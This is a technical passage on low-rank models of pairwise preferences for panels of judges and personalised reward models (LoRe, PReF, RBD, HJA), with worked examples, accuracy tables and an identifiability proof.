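With 20 ratings per person, the single ranking was better than personal rankings on all three datasets. Personal rankings were clearly better on all three only at 100 ratings per person. Twenty ratings each were too few to estimate how people's tastes in films differ.

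The table also makes AltSVM look better than it should, because a hundred ratings produce up to 4,950 comparisons, all consistent with one another. That is much more information than a person would provide by comparing a hundred pairs. When Park and colleagues kept only as many comparisons as ratings, choosing those with the largest gaps between ratings, AltSVM's score at 100 ratings fell to 0.751 on MovieLens 1M, slightly above the single ranking, and to 0.739 on Netflix, below the single ranking.

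The choice of loss mattered too. On MovieLens 1M at 100 ratings, AltSVM scored 0.790 with the support vector loss and 0.745 with the Bradley–Terry loss. But the support vector loss does not produce win probabilities, which an evaluator usually needs to judge how close two items are.

### Ten judges and twenty items

A panel of language models can provide much more data per judge. Suppose 10 judges each make 990 comparisons of 20 items, or about five for each of the 190 pairs. For two patterns, the rule of $r(1+N/K)$ gives six comparisons per judge, so each judge makes 165 times that number.

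The theorems do not formally apply to so much data. Lu and Negahban assume fewer than $d^2\log d$ comparisons, about 610 here, but the panel has 9,900. Park and colleagues allow each judge at most one verdict on each pair. Oh and colleagues require each person to rank at least 24 items. More data cannot make the problem harder. Negahban and colleagues suspect that a similar upper limit in their own theorem comes from the method of proof, because the error in their simulations kept falling beyond that limit.

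The formula of Park and colleagues would be of little use even if it did apply. With two patterns, a largest score of 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, it allows an excess loss of 0.53, while assigning each option a 50% chance in every comparison gives a loss of 0.69.

With 990 comparisons per judge, separate fits are entirely possible, so low rank is no longer necessary. What it still offers is precision. If the items are closely matched and every pair gets equal attention, the standard error of a score difference in a separate fit is about $\sqrt{8/(20\times5.2)}=0.28$. In large samples, the average squared error is proportional to the number of free parameters, which gives these approximate standard errors:

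| Model | Free parameters | 990 comparisons per judge | 99 comparisons per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 190 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Rank three | 78 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Rank two | 54 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Rank one | 28 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

If two patterns describe the panel, a rank-two fit halves the typical error of separate fits, which would need about 3,500 comparisons per judge to match that accuracy. For two items whose true scores differ by 0.4, the difference is 1.4 standard errors in a separate fit and 2.7 in the rank-two fit. The rank-two fit can therefore distinguish some closely scored items that separate fits cannot.

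These figures include only chance error, not the bias from fitting too few patterns. If every judge unduly favours a different item, perhaps a model from its own developer, a rank-two fit will miss most of these preferences.

Weak patterns are also hard to find. With 990 comparisons per judge, chance alone produces a singular value of about 1.5 in the separate estimates. A pattern that typically moves scores by 0.1 has a singular value of about 1.4, so it would not stand out. With 99 comparisons per judge, a pattern would have to move scores by more than about 0.3 to stand out.

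With this much data, the analyst can also use the simpler method of fitting each judge separately and keeping only the largest patterns in the resulting matrix. Yu and colleagues consider this a useful check when each judge has many repeated comparisons spread over most pairs. If the results differ greatly from those of the joint fit, the analyst should find out why before relying on either.

### Two meanings of low rank

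Some papers on "low-rank" ranking study a different matrix, which has a row and a column for each item and none for judges. Its entry for $i$ and $j$ is the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ in a single population.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016) use this matrix to produce one ranking from a random selection of pairs. According to *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (2019), their method applies a function such as the log-odds to the observed results for each pair, which gives a low-rank matrix with missing entries, and then fills in those entries by matrix completion. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) states that the method needs on the order of $rN\log N$ comparisons for rank $r$.

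Under the Bradley–Terry model, each entry of this matrix is $s_i-s_j$, and the matrix has rank two. But rank two also allows rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with log-odds of 1, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\-1&0&1\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two as well.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, model contests without a clear order by limiting the nuclear norm of the item-by-item matrix. Their model allows for cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Such cycles occur in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one style of play can counter another. On professional matches of the game, the model correctly predicted 76.6% of results, compared with 71.3% for the Bradley–Terry model. On men's tennis, which does not produce such cycles, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry,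 at 65.2% against 65.8%.

| | Judge-by-item matrix | Item-by-item matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A judge's score for an item | Log-odds that one item beats another |
| Rank when everyone shares one Bradley–Terry model | One | Two |
| Can represent | Judges with different orders | Cycles in the combined results |
| Cannot represent | A cycle within one judge's choices | Which judge made which choice |

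Disagreement between judges can produce a cycle in the combined results even when each judge ranks the items consistently. Suppose three judges give A, B and C the scores (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 2). If they make equal numbers of comparisons, A beats B 59% of the time, B beats C 59% of the time, and C beats A 59% of the time. An item-by-item model would fit these results exactly but represent only the cycle, whereas a judge-by-item model of rank two would represent each judge as having a clear favourite.

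When the data include who made each comparison, the judge-by-item score matrix is usually the better starting point for a panel. The exception is when a judge's own choices are circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because no score matrix of any rank can represent them. Lee and Chen suggest extending their model to allow for differences between judges as well as cycles.

### Rotation ambiguity

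Different patterns can produce exactly the same scores, so the comparisons do not justify giving the patterns in a fitted model names such as "quality" and "length". Here are two ways to build the invented score matrix. The entries below are the judges' weights.

| | (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Judge 2 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
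| Judge 3 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Judge 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

For judge 3, the first version gives A a score of $1\times1-0.5\times1=0.5$, and the second gives $0.5\times1+1.5\times0=0.5$. The other 15 scores also match, so the two versions give the same predicted probability for every comparison.

The two versions suggest different interpretations of the panel, and no number of comparisons could show which is right. In the first, judges 1 and 3 have opposite tastes on the second pattern, and judge 4 has no interest in it. In the second, no two judges have opposite tastes, and judge 4 cares equally about both patterns.

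The second pair of patterns is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees, apart from a change of sign and length. In general, for any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $A$,

$$UV^\top=(UA)\,(VA^{-\top})^\top$$

so the weights and patterns can change together without affecting $S$. AltSVM's penalty on the squared size of $U$ and $V$ rules out stretching one and shrinking the other, but a rotation leaves those sizes unchanged. Two runs from different starting points can therefore return different patterns with identical predictions.

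Software often chooses one set of patterns by convention, such as making them perpendicular and ordering them by size. This usually makes the answer unique (apart from signs) but does not give it a meaning. For all four invented judges, the largest pattern is roughly proportional to (2, 1, −1, −2), which puts A well ahead of B. Without judge 2, it is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which puts A and B level, even though the remaining judges' preferences have not changed.

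A pattern has a fixed role only if the analyst defines that role explicitly, as Yu and colleagues do by defining the consensus as the judges' average. The scores, each judge's ranking and the similarity between two judges' rows do not depend on the rotation, so the analyst can report them without such a definition. To find out whether judges differ over length, the analyst can check whether some mixture of the patterns matches the items' word counts. The answer will be the same whichever patterns the software returned.

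## Extending low-rank preferences to new responses and new raters

A score matrix has one column for each item in the data, so it cannot score a response that nobody has compared. But training a chatbot on people's preferences requires scores for responses it has just written. Low-rank reward models can score these responses because they calculate each pattern's value from the text of the prompt and response, instead of storing one value per item. They can also estimate a new rater's preferences from a few comparisons.

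### LoRe

In the model of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, rater $k$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$s_k(x,y)=w_{k1}R_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{kB}R_B(x,y)$$

All raters share the basis rewards $R_1$ to $R_B$, but each rater $k$ has their own weights $w_{k1}$ to $w_{kB}$, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. As before, the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a fixed list of responses, the basis rewards are the patterns of a low-rank score matrix.

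The method builds on an existing reward model, whose network converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text. Each basis reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Bose and colleagues leave the network unchanged, so five basis rewards and 643 raters add only about 24,000 parameters.

Training has four steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of both responses in every comparison.
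2. Use the current basis rewards and weights to calculate the preferred response's lead, $d=s_k(x,y^+)-s_k(x,y^-)$.
3. Adjust the basis rewards and everyone's weights together to reduce the loss $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which is large when the model gave the preferred response a low probability. The loss is averaged within each rater first, so people who made many comparisons do not count for more.
4. Repeat with between 2 and 50 basis rewards, and keep the number that best predicts comparisons left out of the fit.

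To add a new rater, the analyst keeps the basis rewards fixed and estimates only that person's weights.

Because of the restriction on the weights, LoRe would need three basis rewards to produce the invented score matrix, even though two patterns were enough to build it. With only two basis rewards, every judge's row would have to lie on the straight line between them, and the rows of judges 1, 2 and 3 do not lie on one line.

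### Estimating a new rater's weights

Suppose there are two basis rewards, one higher for detailed responses and the other higher for short ones. A new rater compares four pairs. In each pair, the detailed response leads by 2 on the first basis reward and trails by 2 on the second. If the rater's weight on the first is $w$, the detailed response leads overall by

$$2w-2(1-w)=4w-2$$

The rater picks the detailed response three times out of four. The best-fitting lead is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so the weights are 0.77 and 0.23.

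The model can now predict the rater's choice between two responses that nobody has compared. If E scores 1 higher than F on the first basis reward and 2 lower on the second, the weighted difference is $0.77\times1-0.23\times2=0.31$, and the model gives a probability of 0.58 that the rater chooses E. For a rater with equal weights, the probability would be 0.38.

However, with only four comparisons, the standard error of $w$ is about 0.29, so the same choices are compatible with a weight of 0.3, which would mean the rater prefers short responses.

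### Tests of LoRe

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with the existing reward model and with a single new reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over raters in the training data and new raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Existing reward model | Single new reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 2,000 simulated | 77.3% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
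| Reddit summaries | 40 paid workers | 56.8% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 1,286 participants | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result shows only that LoRe works when its assumptions hold. Each simulated rater's score was a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, with nonnegative weights that summed to 1, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

The PRISM result looked much more impressive, since new raters had supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. But in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the network with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Fixing the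 bug cut held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

Correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the bug had affected their published accuracies. The published PRISM figure was 71%, not 98%, so it is unclear how much the bug contributed, but the figure is no longer good evidence that personal weights help. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat the Reddit test, where LoRe beat a single new reward model by about three percentage points.

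### Reward factorisation

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use almost the same formula but allow negative weights. They focus on two practical problems: training gives different results each time, and new raters are asked too many questions.

PReF starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. Each entry records which response the rater chose. A singular value decomposition of this table finds its largest patterns, which provide starting values for the weights and basis rewards. Maximum likelihood then refines both, with a penalty on large weights. Leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results vary more between training runs.

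For a new rater, PReF chooses each question to reduce the uncertainty left by earlier answers. In the example above, all four pairs differed in the same way. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, those answers determine only the difference between the weights, so 0.77 and 0.23 would fit exactly as well as 1.77 and 1.23. The most useful next pair would have one response that scores higher on both basis rewards. In simulations, 15 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

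The initial decomposition needs several raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the raters, with 50 judgments per prompt. After ten comparisons from a simulated rater, PReF's personalised answers beat the default ones 80.2% of the time. Answers that followed the participants' own written instructions to the chatbot won 61.9% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of the real participants' preferences, since language models supplied the judgments.

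In a small study with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 15 pairs of answers, and PReF estimated each person's weights from those comparisons. The volunteers then chose between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised version on 15 more prompts. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The volunteers did not see answers personalised for somebody else, so part of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

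### Using known facts about raters

Both methods need some comparisons from a new rater. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead calculate the weights from facts such as age and education. If $z$ is the list of facts about a rater and $e(x,y)$ is the embedding of a response, the score is

$$s(z,x,y)=z^\top\Theta\,e(x,y)$$

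The matrix $\Theta$ describes how each fact changes the value of each part of the embedding. With 20 facts and 4,096 numbers in the embedding, it has 81,920 entries. Restricting it to rank three leaves 12,339 free parameters.

The model can make predictions for someone who has never compared anything, but it gives two people with the same recorded facts identical preferences. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well those facts predict preferences. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested whether six characteristics of PRISM's participants, including age, education and politics, predicted how they used a rating scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in how high people's ratings were overall. This result concerns rating habits rather than preferences, but it is a reason not to assume that demographic facts can replace a person's own comparisons.

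Lee and colleagues also address training data that cover some responses poorly. Their method chooses the response with the best worst-case score, given the uncertainty in $\Theta$. In simulations, it lost less reward than methods without the rank restriction, but its advantage shrank as the true rank rose from one to five. They also tested it on PersonalLLM, but with simulated raters, so there is no evidence yet that it predicts real people's choices.

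### Reward Basis Decomposition

If people's preferences are mostly alike, a low-rank reward model may predict well without learning anything about individuals. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, makes this easy to check by splitting each rater's weights in two:

$$w_k=\bar w+\delta_k$$

All raters share $\bar w$, and $\delta_k$ is rater $k$'s deviation from it. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed. The weights can be negative, so one rater can like a feature that another dislikes.

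Comparisons alone do not determine this split, because adding a quantity to $\bar w$ and subtracting it from every $\delta_k$ changes no prediction. RBD determines it by penalizing the size of both the shared reward and the deviations. In the main experiments on the shared reward, the penalty on deviations was 1,000 times stronger. At that setting, the best fit puts nearly everything the raters have in common into the shared reward, making it almost exactly the average of the raters' rewards, like the consensus in HJA.

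Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on 200 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The raters had made a median of 225 comparisons each. RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model and 61% for the corrected version of LoRe. LoRe had predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had largely memorised them. Eldagla and colleagues attribute RBD's advantage to its penalties, which limit memorisation.

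Setting all the individual terms to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing the penalty on deviations did not help, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons. On PRISM, where the median rater had 15 held-out pairs, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than the reward of another person chosen at random.

The results for 60 new raters on Community Alignment were similar:

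| Comparisons from each new rater | Existing reward model | Shared reward only | Shared reward plus individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With few comparisons, the individual weights mostly fitted noise. Even with 50, they were no improvement on treating the new rater like everyone else.

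RBD would have given the same results if it were unable to detect individual preferences. To test this possibility, Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of raters had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so RBD would probably have found a strong split of this kind in the real data if there had been one.

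A second test used 60 simulated raters with different mixtures of ten preferences, such as a liking for variety. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. The problem was easier than it sounds, because one basis reward with positive and negative weights already reached 89%, which suggests that most of the disagreement lay along one dimension. Even so, RBD matched only about half of the raters to the preferences they had been assigned.

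These tests show only that the methods could not use individual differences in two large datasets. The raters may still have had differing preferences that were too weak for the tests to detect, or that the embeddings did not record. The embeddings came from a network trained to score responses for everybody, which may have discarded details that matter only to some people.

### Interpreting the shared reward

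Each reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so it corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, and responses further along that direction score higher. Individual basis rewards have no fixed meaning because of rotation ambiguity, but the shared direction is the same whichever basis the software returns.

To find out which qualities score highly along the shared direction, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for 11 concepts, such as confidence. For each concept, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in that respect, and they averaged the differences between the embeddings. They then measured the cosine between the resulting direction and the shared one, where 1 means the two are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

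Seven concepts were closer to the shared direction than chance would explain. Some of that similarity came from the existing reward model. After its direction was removed, five were still closer than chance would explain: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Response length did not explain the results, since always picking the response with more words matched only 50.8% of choices.

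These labels describe very little of the shared direction. Confidence had the largest cosine, 0.077, which accounts for about 0.6% of the direction's squared length. The labels also depend on which language model wrote the examples. When a second model wrote examples for six of the concepts from the same prompts, the average cosine between the two versions of a concept was 0.67. The two versions of repetition pointed in partly opposite directions, and diversity no longer passed the test against chance.

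The direction is less stable than its predictions. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to separate halves of the raters, the two shared directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. Different directions can rank real responses almost identically if they differ mainly along dimensions where real responses vary little. Studying which responses a reward model scores highly is therefore safer than naming the direction it uses.

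The shared direction did not transfer well to another dataset. When fitted to PRISM, it predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the existing reward model. The individual terms carried no reproducible signal on real data, so Eldagla and colleagues interpreted individual directions only for simulated raters, and the method has not yet identified what real people disagree about.

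### Adapting without a basis

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the network itself for each rater instead of estimating the rater's weights on a set of basis rewards. All the adjustments share one matrix, which reduces the data needed. On Reddit summaries, the method was 74.65% accurate, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method.

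In-context adaptation requires no fitting for a new rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer on many people's choices. The transformer then takes a few of a new person's choices as input and predicts the next one.

They prove that a simplified, one-layer version can remain wrong about some raters however many choices it is given. The network in effect averages the choices, and this average flattens out as preferences get stronger. If one response leads by 1, the average choice (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1) is 0.46. If it leads by 4, the average is 0.96, about twice as much. The network applies the same linear correction to everyone, which cannot undo this flattening for every rater.

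Response times can fix the problem, because people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the standard model of decision times that Sun and colleagues use, a decision with a lead of 4 takes about half as long on average as one with a lead of 1. Dividing the average choice by the average time therefore gives a number four times as large for the lead of 4, which matches the ratio of the leads.

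They tested the idea on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The table shows accuracy for people unlike those in the training data.

| Choices given as input | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The proof applies only to this shortcut. Maximum likelihood can still recover a rater's weights from choices alone if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons are numerous and varied enough. Response times would be a poor guide for language-model judges, because their speed depends on hardware and output length. The probabilities that BT-sigma uses would work better for those judges.

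Per-rater shrinkage, the method of Raj, makes a smaller correction. It requires numerical ratings, and estimates a slope and an offset for each rater to convert a shared reward model's score into that person's rating. A few ratings give unreliable estimates, so the method pulls each one towards the population average:

$$\hat\alpha_k^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_k\hat\alpha_k+(1-\omega_k)\bar\alpha,\qquad \omega_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k}$$

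Here $\hat\alpha_k$ is the rater's estimated slope, $\bar\alpha$ is the average slope, $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes across raters, and $V_k$ is the sampling variance of the rater's estimate. If the two variances are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. More ratings reduce $V_k$ and so give the rater's own estimate more weight. The offset has a similar formula.

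On PRISM's 100-point scale, shrinkage reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). Separate estimates without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points. The method needed about five ratings per person to beat a single conversion for everyone.

Little of this gain carries over to pairwise comparisons. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, but an offset, like a judge's leniency, cancels out when two responses are compared. The slope, like a judge's sensitivity, remains, and correcting it can make predicted probabilities more accurate without reversing any preference. Accuracy on pairs therefore stayed at 68.3%.

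### When a score matrix is enough

These methods are unnecessary for ranking a fixed set of models. The judges can compare every model directly, so the score matrix already has a column for each one, and no scores need to be predicted from the text.

Adding new judges or new models doesn't require a reward model either. We can determine a new judge's weights from ordinary comparisons of the existing models, as we did for judge 4 in the invented matrix. A new model has one unknown value in each pattern, and we can determine these values by having the existing judges compare its answers with those of other models. Using a reward model to score the answers instead would amount to adding another judge with its own biases.

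Reward models become useful when responses must be scored without a judge seeing them, as in training, or when preferences depend on the content of the prompt, which the counts leave out. Even then, a single well-regularised reward model is a sensible starting point. Weights for individual raters are worth adding only if they predict each rater's held-out choices better than the shared reward does.

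## Separating consensus from disagreement in an identifiable factor model

A fitted low-rank matrix predicts each judge's choices, but its patterns have no fixed meaning, because rotating them changes no prediction. HJA (short for Heterogeneous Judge-Aware ranking), the factor model of Yu and colleagues, adds rules that give each part a definite role. It writes judge $k$'s score for item $i$ as

$$S_{ki}=\gamma_k\mu_i+U_{k1}V_{i1}+\dots+U_{kr}V_{ir}$$

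In matrix form, HJA is $S=\gamma\mu^\top+UV^\top$. The first term multiplies each item's consensus score $\mu_i$ by each judge's sensitivity $\gamma_k$. The second term is the residual disagreement, a low-rank mix of $r$ patterns $V$ with judges' weights $U$. When $r=0$, there is no residual and HJA reduces to the sensitivity-only model.

### The coding example by hand

Three steps split up the scores of the coding expert and the two generalists:

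1. Average the three judges' rows. This gives the consensus, (0, 1, −1).
2. Multiply each judge's scores by the consensus scores, item by item, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared consensus scores, which is 2. For the expert this gives $(1\times0+0.5\times1+1.5\times1)/2=1$. For each generalist it gives $(1.25+0.75)/2=1$. These are the sensitivities.
3. Subtract each judge's sensitivity times the consensus from that judge's scores. What remains is the residual.

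| | Scores for A, B, C | Sensitivity times consensus | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 0, 1, −1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Each generalist | −0.5, 1.25, −0.75 | 0, 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

Each generalist's residual is the expert's multiplied by −0.5, so one pattern is enough.

B's consensus score is one point higher than A's. The expert's residual shifts the difference by 1.5 points in A's favor, so A is half a point ahead for this expert. The HJA ranking is therefore B, A, C for the panel and A, B, C for the expert.

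Because A's consensus score is zero, sensitivity in this example is half B's lead over C for a given judge. That lead is 2 for all three judges, so they are equally sensitive. The sensitivity-only model gave the expert the lowest sensitivity on the panel because lowering sensitivity was the only way to represent the expert's preference for A.

The example shows how HJA works but doesn't test it. A table of three judges and three items has only six free scores, and HJA with one residual pattern has six free parameters. The model can match any table of this size exactly, unless the average of its rows is zero.

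### The rules that fix each part

The formula alone allows many splits of the same matrix, so Yu and colleagues use normalisations to rule them out. Two of these use the term "perpendicular". Two lists are perpendicular if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For example, the consensus (0, 1, −1) is perpendicular to the expert's residual (1, −0.5, −0.5).

| Rule | What could change without it |
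|---|---|
| The consensus and every residual pattern add up to zero across items | Any constant could be added to all of a judge's scores |
| The sensitivities average 1 | The consensus could double while every sensitivity halved, or both could change sign |
| The judges' weights on each residual pattern add up to zero | Part of a residual pattern could move into the consensus |
| Every residual pattern is perpendicular to the consensus | Part of the residual could move into the sensitivities |
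| Residual patterns are perpendicular to each other and have a mean square of 1; the judges' weights on them are also perpendicular and strictly decrease in size from one pattern to the next | The patterns could be stretched, rotated or reordered |

The third rule matters most for the published ranking. Without it, an analyst could call the expert's scores the consensus and describe each generalist as departing from them by (−1.5, 0.75, 0.75). Every probability would stay the same, but the "consensus" would put A first. The rule makes the residuals sum to zero across the panel, so the consensus has to be the average of the panel's scores.

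### Proof that the parts are identifiable

Suppose we know the exact probability of every outcome the judges could produce, as we would with unlimited data. Yu and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine all the parts of the model, apart from some signs. The proof recovers them one at a time:

1. **The score matrix.** The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ equal $S_{ki}-S_{kj}$. If the judge's comparison graph is connected, adding these differences along a chain of comparisons gives the difference between any two items. Centring then fixes the level of the row.
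2. **The consensus.** Averaging the formula over judges gives
$$\frac1K\sum_k S_{ki}=\Big(\frac1K\sum_k\gamma_k\Big)\mu_i+\sum_{\ell}\Big(\frac1K\sum_k U_{k\ell}\Big)V_{i\ell}=\mu_i$$
because the first bracket is 1 and the others are 0.
3. **The sensitivities.** Multiplying a judge's scores by the consensus scores and adding up removes the residual, which is perpendicular to the consensus. This leaves
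$$\sum_i S_{ki}\mu_i=\gamma_k\sum_i\mu_i^2\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma_k=\frac{\sum_i S_{ki}\mu_i}{\sum_i\mu_i^2}$$
4. **The residual patterns.** Subtracting $\gamma\mu^\top$ from $S$ leaves $UV^\top$. The last rule in the table makes this product a singular value decomposition, which is unique up to sign when the nonzero singular values all differ.

The signs are still not identified, because flipping the sign of a pattern and of all the judges' weights on it leaves their product unchanged. Yu and colleagues fix the signs by requiring the first nonzero weight on each pattern to be positive.

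The proof so far shows that a matrix has at most one decomposition. A decomposition exists for any centred matrix whose average row is not zero and whose remainder has distinct singular values, because applying steps 2 to 4 to it gives parts that obey every rule. For example, averaging the formula for $\gamma_k$ over judges gives $\sum_i\mu_i^2/\sum_i\mu_i^2=1$, as the second rule requires.

If two singular values are equal, the individual patterns are not unique, but the consensus, the sensitivities and each judge's total residual still are. The sensitivities need not be perpendicular to the residual weights. The published proof includes the claim that they are, but the argument holds without it.

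Step 1 depends on which pairs each judge compared, so Fang and colleagues define identifiability relative to the comparison graph. When a judge's graph is disconnected, HJA can still determine that judge's row if the other judges link the separate parts and every small change to the matrix that keeps its low-rank form would alter at least one observed comparison. Yu and colleagues advise avoiding disconnected graphs because the second condition is hard to check.

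### Zero and negative sensitivity

A judge can have zero sensitivity and still have strong preferences. A judge who guesses has a score of zero for every item, so both the sensitivity and the residual are zero. Now suppose the consensus scores for items A, B and C are (0, 1, −1) and another judge's scores are (2, −1, −1). This judge prefers A to each of the others 95% of the time and has no preference between B and C. These scores are perpendicular to the consensus, so the sensitivity is again zero, but the residual is large. A sensitivity-only model with the same consensus would predict that both judges choose at random.

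A negative sensitivity means that the judge's scores run against the consensus overall. Xu and colleagues note that JA-Ranking's formula would still work with negative sensitivities, but reversing the signs of all the scores and all the sensitivities would leave every probability unchanged. They rule out this reversal by requiring positive sensitivities. HJA requires only that the sensitivities average 1, which settles the overall sign and still allows individual sensitivities to be negative.

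Suppose five judges give A and B the scores 1 and −1, and four judges give them −1 and 1. The consensus is (1/9, −1/9). Each majority judge has a sensitivity of 9 and each minority judge has −9, although none of them is especially sharp. These sensitivities are large because the formula divides by the squared length of the consensus, which is tiny when the judges' scores nearly cancel. If one of the five changed sides, the consensus would reverse, and so would the sign of every other judge's sensitivity. Large sensitivities of both signs therefore suggest that the consensus is fragile.

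If the judges' scores average to zero for every item, HJA has no consensus. This happens with the three judges whose combined preferences formed a cycle, with scores of (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 2). There is then no consensus to measure sensitivity against, so the whole matrix is disagreement.

### The same matrices as a low-rank model

HJA with $r$ residual patterns can represent exactly the same matrices as a centred low-rank model of rank $r+1$, provided that the average row is not zero. (The decomposition also needs distinct singular values to be unique.)

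HJA's matrices have rank $r+1$ because they combine $r+1$ patterns, the consensus and $r$ residual patterns, and neither the patterns nor the judges' weights on them are redundant. The patterns are mutually orthogonal, so none is a linear combination of the others. The sensitivities average 1 and every set of residual weights averages zero, so no linear combination of residual weights can reproduce the sensitivities.

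Conversely, the rows of any centred matrix of rank $r+1$ with a nonzero average row span a space of $r+1$ dimensions. The consensus lies in that space because it is an average of the rows. Steps 2 and 3 remove each row's component along the consensus, which reduces the dimension by exactly one and leaves a residual of rank $r$.

These steps are much older than HJA. *The Centroid Decomposition* (Chu and Funderlic, 2002) traces them to the analysis of test scores, where Burt used them in 1917 and Thurstone gave the fullest description in 1931. In this centroid method, the first factor is the average of the rows, and each row's loading is its projection onto that average. Once these projections are subtracted, the rows average to zero, so averaging them again would not produce a second factor. The centroid method therefore reverses the signs of some rows before averaging again. HJA uses a singular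 value decomposition instead.

Because of this equivalence, HJA cannot represent any preferences that an ordinary low-rank model cannot. For 10 judges and 20 items, HJA with one residual pattern and the rank-two model both have 54 free parameters. Maximum likelihood also gives both models the same scores and predictions, except in the exceptional case where the fitted rows average to zero. If HJA predicts choices better than a pooled or sensitivity-only fit, a plain rank-two fit should too.

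HJA adds a fixed meaning for each part of the model. By contrast, *EigenBench* (2025), a test in which language models judge each other's values, gives each judge a "lens" and each judged model a "disposition", both lists of numbers, and multiplies them to get a score. It has no separate consensus term, so its formula doesn't distinguish dimensions of agreement from dimensions of dispute. An analyst who has a fitted low-rank matrix can still obtain HJA's parts by applying steps 2 to 4 to it.

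Giving each judge a separate sensitivity also keeps differences in sharpness from looking like disagreement. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) has a common score for each item and a personal deviation for each annotator, but no sensitivity. In a panel of only judges 1 and 2 from the invented score matrix, judge 2's scores are twice judge 1's. If the common scores are the average of the two judges' scores, (2.25, 0.75, −0.75, −2.25), then judge 2 deviates by (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75) and judge 1 by the opposite amount. The judges appear to have opposite tastes, even though they rank the items identically. HJA gives them sensitivities of 0.67 and 1.33 and no residual.

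### Whose consensus it is

The consensus is identifiable, but only as the average of a particular panel. In the coding example, suppose a share $p$ of the panel are experts and the rest are generalists. The consensus scores are then

$$\mu_A=1.5p-0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu_B=1.25-0.75p$$

so A overtakes B only when $p$ is greater than 7/9. On a panel of nine, seven experts produce a tie, and it takes an eighth to put the working answer first.

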